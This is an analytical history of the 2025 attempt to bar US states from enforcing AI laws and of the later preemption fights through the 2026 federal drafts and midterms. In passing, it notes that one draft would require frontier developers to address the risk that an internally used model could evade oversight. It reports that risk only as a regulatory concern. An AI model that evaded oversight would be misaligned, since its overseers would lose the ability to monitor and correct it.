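Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had objected to the ban in May, announced on June 29 that she had reached a deal with Cruz, according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. The text of the deal, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, would have barred states that took any of the new $500 million from enforcing their AI laws for five years, unless an exemption applied, while letting states that declined the money keep enforcing theirs. The draft set aside $25 million for negotiating bulk discounts, so an equal split of the rest among all fifty states would have given each $9.5 million.

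The draft also fixed the problem with the "and" in the House text. A generally applicable law, such as an ordinary fraud statute, no longer had to promote AI to be exempt. The draft's examples were laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the protection of a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) attributed these changes to consumer advocates as well as to Blackburn.

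But the exemption now covered only laws that could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" while reasonably serving their own broader purposes. On this point the deal was worse for the states than the June 5 text, which had exempted generally applicable laws without any such test. The AFL-CIO, in a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats circulated, noted that the test would also apply to common law, the judge-made rules behind lawsuits for negligence and fraud. Ben Winters, who had helped write the Zero Trust proposals and now worked at the Consumer Federation of America, called the provision "anti-democratic" in *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025).

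### The June 30 letter and the ELVIS Act

On Monday, June 30, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) wrote to Senate leaders about this five-year draft and asked the Senate to remove the moratorium altogether. Common Sense Media, Encode AI, Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation headed the list, and Accountable Tech signed further down. The signers also included the NAACP, Greenpeace, the conservative Center for Arizona Policy, four music organizations, and an Oregon broadband partnership with an interest in BEAD.

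The groups' main legal argument was that the new exemptions would not protect the laws they were meant for. They wrote that many of these laws "burden AI systems by design" because legislators passed them to deal with problems algorithms had created.

Their example was Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act, which extended an older law on names and likenesses to cover voices. It also lets people sue suppliers of software made mainly to copy someone's voice or likeness without permission. The Cruz-Blackburn draft lists this kind of law as exempt, though it does not name the act.

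If Tennessee had taken some of the $500 million, a company later sued by a singer over a voice-cloning tool it sells would have argued that the act's rule on software falls almost entirely on AI, so the burden is disproportionate and the exemption does not apply.

Tennessee could have replied that the burden test applied only to common law, the last item on the list. Arnold and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought this argument would probably fail. In *The AI Moratorium* (2025), published on the night of the deal, they pointed to a comma that separates the test from the whole list. They added that common law is general by nature, so of all the items it least needs a test of whether it singles out AI.

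Tennessee had a better reply, that the draft does not specify what the burden must be proportionate to. The groups assumed it would be compared with the burden on everything that isn't AI, a test that a law written for AI would nearly always fail. But the clause ends with the law's "underlying purposes", so a court might instead have asked whether the burden was excessive for the law's aims. A rule against selling tools to clone singers' voices without their permission would probably have passed the second test.

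The act was in real danger, but the groups overstated the case by calling it "certain to have a disproportionate impact on AI". They also wrote that states would have to "prove" that their laws met the test, though the draft did not assign the burden of proof to anyone.

Blackburn had said that Cruz agreed to exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". Cruz told reporters that the text preserved states' power to protect consumers and creators "without giving the Left a backdoor" to push a "woke social agenda" through AI rules. He evidently wanted to limit the exemption, and the burden test did so. The two senators could have exempted the ELVIS Act by name if both wanted it to survive.

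The R Street Institute, the think tank where the idea of the moratorium began, defended the wording in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It argued that the new language only clarified an existing exemption, and that states would stretch that exemption to regulate AI under other names. The prediction about states is plausible, since "child online safety" is a broad term. But the new language did more than clarify the exemption, because it added a burden test.

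### The letter's other arguments

The groups warned that vague standards would let companies challenge "nearly any state law in court". Their warning was well founded for states that took the money. Bullock and Arnold (2025) concluded in an earlier commentary, also titled *The AI Moratorium*, that companies could probably enforce the ban themselves, because courts had allowed such suits under a similarly worded airline law. A company could have asked a federal court to block a state law before the state enforced it, or raised the moratorium as a defense once the state sued. NetChoice's lawsuits against the Kids Codes suggest that the industry would have used both routes.

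These private suits were also a problem for Cruz under the Byrd rule. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), Arnold and Bullock argued that a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could be a condition of a grant, but giving outside companies a right to sue could not. They found that the problem remained in the text as of the afternoon of June 30.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell takes such arguments too far by including a 1981 Arkansas robocall law in her list of laws in danger. A machine that dials numbers and plays a recording is hard to call AI, because it doesn't produce a score, classification or recommendation. Her examples of chatbot disclosure laws and limits on rent-setting software are much stronger. The coalition was right that Cruz and Blackburn had left the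 broad definitions unchanged.

The groups wrote that the draft failed to specify whether states taking the new funds could lose their original BEAD allotments. This criticism was fair, and even a little cautious. The draft initially made only the new money conditional, but a separate clause let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds awarded to" a state that took new money and then broke the pause. That clause did not limit the withdrawal to the new funds, so Utah might have risked its original $317 million for about $9.5 million more. Cruz and Cantwell were still arguing over BEAD that day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*.

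The groups then argued that the moratorium would not even end the patchwork, since many states with AI laws could afford to turn the money down. This is convincing, because California was unlikely to give up its AI laws for a few million dollars, and the business groups had worried most about the strictest states. But the argument conflicts with the groups' opening claim that the draft threatened safeguards "in all fifty states". If most states could safely decline, Tennessee could have declined too and kept the ELVIS Act. The draft was a national threat only if Lutnick could pressure states into taking the money. Cantwell argued that he could do this by refusing to approve their broadband plans, which was possible but more speculative than the risk to states that took the money.

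The groups also warned that "temporary" federal moratoria "can easily become permanent", but gave no example. A good example is the ban on state taxes on internet access, which Congress passed in 1998 for three years, kept extending, and made permanent in 2016. The R Street Institute's remark that five years was "still a good start" would not have reassured anyone worried about a repeat. However, extending the AI moratorium would have needed another act of Congress.

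The groups made one plain mistake in the letter, writing that participating states would be at the mercy of tech companies "for a decade", although they acknowledged the five-year term two paragraphs later. The phrase is probably left over from arguments against the earlier text. The groups had little time to check the letter because the deal was about a day old, and they complained that the moratorium itself had been drafted in a hurry.

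### The last hours

On Monday morning the deal seemed likely to hold. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, in The Verge, gives the fullest account of what followed. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, called Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and asked for the first hour of Bannon's show to attack the deal. Davis told him the deal was "actually worse than the original". Bannon then spoke to Blackburn and promised his audience's support if she gave up the compromise. Meanwhile, Cantwell's office was circulating the coalition's letter in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. It had also filed an amendment to remove the provision.

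Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced that Blackburn had changed her mind, and she confirmed it two hours later. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*, she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal ones, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. At about 9 p.m. she filed her own amendment to strike the moratorium, with Cantwell as cosponsor. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, joined them.

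The Senate voted at around 4:30 on Tuesday morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The amendment passed 99 to 1. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted against. In her floor speech, Blackburn listed AI and privacy bills that Congress had failed to pass and said the states had acted instead, as Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

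### Why the moratorium lost

The 99 votes overstate the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz eventually backed the amendment, conceding that many senators "would prefer not to vote" on the question, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Once the amendment had a majority, Republicans who favored the moratorium gained nothing by defending it on the record. In a letter signed with other advocacy groups, Friends of the Earth (2025) argued more broadly that Big Tech tends to lose whenever Congress votes in public. This helps explain the lopsided count, but not how the opponents won a majority.

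They needed 51 votes for that, and Democrats and their allies had 47. Before the deal, The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) had named Republicans Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the ban's most ardent opponents. If all four had held firm, the ban would already have been losing. By Monday night, Nguyen counted only Blackburn, Hawley and Paul with the Democrats, which made a tie, and a tied amendment fails. Collins then supplied the likely 51st vote. The explanation therefore has to account mainly for a handful of Republicans, above all Blackburn.

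Republican state officials had given them political cover. On June 27, 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the provision. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led them and credited Blackburn after the vote, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Attorneys general from both parties also objected, 37 by Nguyen's count and 40 according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. This pressure probably made the majority for the ban fragile, but most of it came before the deal, so it can't by itself explain why Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day.

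Bannon and Davis have a more direct claim to credit. Davis said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times, and that he had urged Trump's team to keep the president quiet. Both men had an interest in taking credit, and Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. But Republican staffers and tech lobbyists also credited them, as did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which had signed the coalition's letter and so had reason to credit the coalition instead.

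Trump's silence on the compromise also mattered, because a public endorsement might have kept some Republicans' support. Cruz said the president had called it "a terrific agreement", but Trump never said anything specific about it in public, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025).

The music industry's influence is plausible but poorly documented. Tennessee's musicians are Blackburn's constituents, and her statement on the vote mentioned "Tennessee creators" alongside children (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). She had cited the ELVIS Act since May, so she already knew it mattered, but the coalition may have told her that her own compromise failed to protect it.

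Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) provides the best evidence that advocacy groups influenced the outcome. It reports that groups warned that all $42 billion of BEAD money was at risk, which led the parliamentarian to look harder at the text. It also reports that after the deal they attacked the burden test as a loophole, and Blackburn backed out. The claim about the parliamentarian is fairly believable because the June 27 rewrite addressed the problem the groups had raised, though Cantwell was raising it too. The evidence that they swayed Blackburn is mostly timing. Her reference to "those who need these protections the most" suggests that she had heard from such people, and bereaved parents were among those lobbying, but it does not show that the letter changed her mind. None of these accounts singles out Accountable Tech.

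In a statement from Accountable Tech (2025), Nicole Gill said the group had worked with dozens of others to generate "thousands of calls and messages" asking senators to remove the provision. This was a modest and reasonable claim to a share in a large effort, although she gave no figure for the group's own part. She was less careful when she said that the Senate's 99 to 1 vote had "affirmed" the states' right and responsibility to lead, because Cruz had voted yes and still wanted the ban.

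Gill seems to have understood this, because she added that the fight was "far from over". The bill still had to go back to the House, and she warned members not to revive the ban there or in any later legislation, "no matter what name it goes by". Restoring it would have been risky for House leaders. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill in May without knowing the moratorium was in it, had said she would vote against any version that kept it. The House passed the Senate's text unchanged on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day.

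## The July 2025 letter, the group's closure and the later preemption fights

Gill's warning that the ban might return under another name soon looked justified. An opinion piece in The Hill that July pointed to a draft White House AI plan under which the federal government could withhold money from states with "restrictive" AI rules.

### The coalition letter

Accountable Tech and more than 170 other signers wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress to head off a revival of the moratorium. The letter is undated, but it refers to the Senate's July 1 vote as past and to the administration's AI Action Plan, released on July 23, as "forthcoming", so the signers must have sent it between those dates.

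Common Sense Media, Encode AI, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, Young People's Alliance and the children's group Fairplay headed the list of signatories. Many of the others were anti-trafficking charities and foundations named after children who had died. Two state legislators, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia and Vermont Democrat Monique Priestley, also signed.

The signers opened with a tally of the moratorium's opponents. They claimed "4 in 5 of Americans", the inflated figure from the Echelon poll, and oddly counted the petition's 60,000 signatures as part of that figure. They said 260 state legislators from both parties had objected in June, half the Transparency Coalition's total. Their number is probably right, since they linked to the legislators' letter.

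They argued against reviving the moratorium because Congress had been slow to respond to social media while states had passed laws, and AI was moving too fast for another such delay. They opposed any moratorium on state AI laws, however short or narrow. They also wrote that both civil and criminal laws were necessary, so an exemption for criminal penalties like the one in the House text would not have satisfied them.

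The signers then set out what AI safety law should contain:

- risk-based audits and transparency requirements
- testing before and after release, as with drugs and cars
- privacy laws that give families control over what they tell AI systems, and over their likenesses and original work
- safe design for products that children use, such as AI companions and tutors
- a right to an explanation and to human review when software makes an important decision about someone, for example in hiring or health care
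- liability for the companies that develop and deploy high-risk tools, as well as for people who misuse them
- protection for whistleblowers inside the companies

The July list is much milder than the Zero Trust proposals of 2023, which Accountable Tech had written with only two partners. It has no outright bans and does not call for breaking up cloud companies or requiring a regulator's approval before release. A coalition that ranged from the AI Now Institute to the Council of Catholic Women would have struggled to agree on such measures. The signers were also concerned mainly with children and consumers, and they did not mention catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, which became the main subject of the federal drafts a year later.

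"Federal action to protect kids, families, and all consumers is welcome", the coalition wrote, provided that it did not come at the expense of the states' authority. In practice this means a federal minimum that states can exceed. The signers called the states' authority constitutional. But the Constitution also lets Congress override state law in areas it may regulate, including interstate commerce, so whether it should do so for AI is a political question.

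The Action Plan could bar states from federal funds because of their "AI regulatory climate", according to *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ Includes Zombie AI Moratorium* (2025) by Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. The group and more than 140 organizations sent Trump a separate protest. Demand Progress exaggerated when it said that both chambers had "overwhelmingly voted to reject" the moratorium, since the House had passed it in May and never voted on it separately.

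### The closure

On August 14, Accountable Tech (2025) announced on Bluesky that after five years it had "made the decision to wind down operations". Eight days later it introduced its followers to its partner Design It For Us, a youth-led coalition founded in 2023. In what it called its last thread, on August 28, it said that "the fight continues with our partner".

The group left its website largely unchanged. In August 2026, the page with Accountable Tech's *Statement on the Vermont Legislature’s Passage of the Age Appropriate Design Code* (2025) still included a call to "join the fight", and the newest item in the newsroom was Gill's statement on the Senate vote.

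The two organizations were already close. Zamaan Qureshi was co-chair of Design It For Us and a senior campaigns associate at Accountable Tech, according to Tech Policy Press' *Zamaan Qureshi*. Five of the coalition's members had tested Instagram's Teen Accounts for Accountable Tech that spring. But Design It For Us works on protecting young people online, which was only part of what Accountable Tech did, so it was not an obvious choice to take over the proposals on cloud monopolies or software that manages workers.

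There is no public explanation of why the group closed, or why it could not continue alongside a coalition it already worked with. There is also no public evidence that it lost funding, though that is an obvious possibility. The North Fund's tax return doesn't show the group's own budget, so outsiders can't check whether its income had fallen. Only the timing links the closure to the moratorium campaign.

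### The defense bill and the executive order

Republicans tried again that autumn. In *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, Quinlan (2025) reported on November 19 that they were circulating new language to block the enforcement of state AI laws. They hoped to add it to the defense bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress passes it every year. Trump had said nothing specific in public about the June compromise, but this time he endorsed the idea.

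The Byrd rule did not apply to the defense bill, but the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so the moratorium's supporters could not pass it without Democrats. Markey and Warren (2025), the two Democratic senators from Massachusetts, pointed this out to their colleagues on November 20 and urged them to oppose the whole bill if it included the moratorium. Democrats could not make as strong a threat in June, when Republicans needed only a simple majority. The two senators also called the ban "a massive giveaway to Big Tech", which is almost exactly what Alison Rice had called it.

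Demand Progress gathered more than 250 organizations, including Mozilla and SAG-AFTRA, for a letter against the provision. House members also opposed it in a November 26 letter released by Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, and objected to an executive order that the White House was planning. Negotiators left the moratorium out of the final defense bill.

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and to withhold from the states that had them the BEAD money left after they had paid for building networks. Trump was using his own authority to make a threat that the Senate had just refused to write into law.

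The order did not repeal any state law. The task force can only ask judges to strike one down, and it must show that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since that December and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws. EPIC is right about presidents, but its argument about agencies is weaker, because a regulation can override state law if Congress has given the agency the power to issue it.

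The largest states kept legislating on AI, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order. The order may have discouraged smaller states from passing laws, but this effect is hard to measure because there is no record of bills that were never introduced.

### The 2026 drafts

In 2026, supporters of preemption in Congress began to offer federal rules in return for it. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, who had defended the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would preempt for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people and companies use or deploy AI.

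In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework. They would have to explain how they decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to cover the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model), their response to safety incidents, and the risk that a model used internally could evade oversight. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the leading laboratories would face audits twice a year.

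The federal draft would displace New York's RAISE Act but could impose far tougher penalties, up to $1 million a day for violations.

Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards. The draft itself makes no distinction between federalizing these laws and preempting them. California would also lose a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI content.

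Advocates quickly objected. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the bill would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the bill's attention to catastrophic risk but did not think it justified preemption. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported, although two of Trahan's Democratic colleagues had joined in releasing it. Congress has not enacted the bill.

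The Senate's version would go further. Ted Cruz was negotiating with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill for the most advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized Reuters reporting that the bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to try to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

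Cruz's role is striking because in 2025 he had tried to stop states from enforcing AI rules without proposing any federal ones. A power to block model releases is closer to the approval regime in the Zero Trust proposals than anything Congress had considered by early 2025. But Zero Trust would have required a company to show that its model was safe, whereas under this bill the government would apparently have to act to stop a release.

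On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill seemed possible within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go, including one over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress in January.

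### Which of the 2025 arguments still apply

The opponents' best argument in 2025 was that Congress would remove state rules without replacing them. That argument is much weaker against the 2026 drafts, at least on the safety of the most powerful models. It still applies to California's training-data law, which Trahan's office listed as preempted rather than federalized.

The House draft also would not threaten most of the laws that opponents used as examples in 2025. The Illinois Video Interview Act regulates how employers use software, so Illinois could keep enforcing it. The Kids Codes would mostly be safe for the same reason. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is a little less certain, because a company that makes voice-cloning tools could argue that a rule against supplying them regulates development. The Senate negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether their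 bill would be as narrow.

The House draft's main duties fall on the largest developers, so it would also be hard to call it simply a gift to Big Tech. Those developers would gain a single national standard but would have to submit to audits and face large fines.

The argument about speed still holds, because for three years a state that discovered a new danger in how companies build models could not pass a law on it and would have to persuade Congress to act instead. The warning that temporary bans tend to become permanent also applies, because Congress could extend the three-year period.

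The patchwork argument is somewhat stronger than in 2025, when supporters mostly cited the number of bills, because three large states now have frontier safety laws. The laws are similar, though, so the cost of complying with all three is probably modest for companies of that size.

### The successor campaigns

In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Public Citizen, two of the three groups that started the 2025 petition, ran another with Demand Progress. It urged the House Democratic AI Commission, which was expected to help set the party's position, to oppose preemption. ARI's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* reports over 25,000 petitions, about as many as the 2025 campaign had at its first announcement.

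The organizers had improved their method since 2025, when they gave only a national total. They could now tell the commission's three co-chairs that more than 3,000 petitions came from their own districts. The co-chairs were also a sensible target, because it was clear after the defense bill that preemption needed Democratic votes. The organizers still cited the 81% figure from the Echelon poll, but that poll had asked about a ban lasting "a full decade", so it is weak evidence of what voters think of a three-year ban that comes with federal rules.

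ARI also ran advertisements in Massachusetts the week Trahan released the draft, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, one of the lead signers of the July 2025 letter, campaigned against eleven preemption bills and warned that state progress on child safety could disappear if even one passed. That warning may be true of some of the bills, but it overstates the threat from one like the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which leaves states free to regulate the use of AI.

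### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Republicans will then lose budget reconciliation, the route they used in 2025, because it starts with a budget resolution that both houses have to adopt. They could still pass preemption in a bipartisan bill, but Democrats would want substantial federal duties in return.

Democrats can't impose their own terms either. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that any bill has to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, and hopes this will produce a modest compromise. A deadlock seems at least as likely, and would leave the state laws in force unless the Justice Department persuades judges to strike them down.
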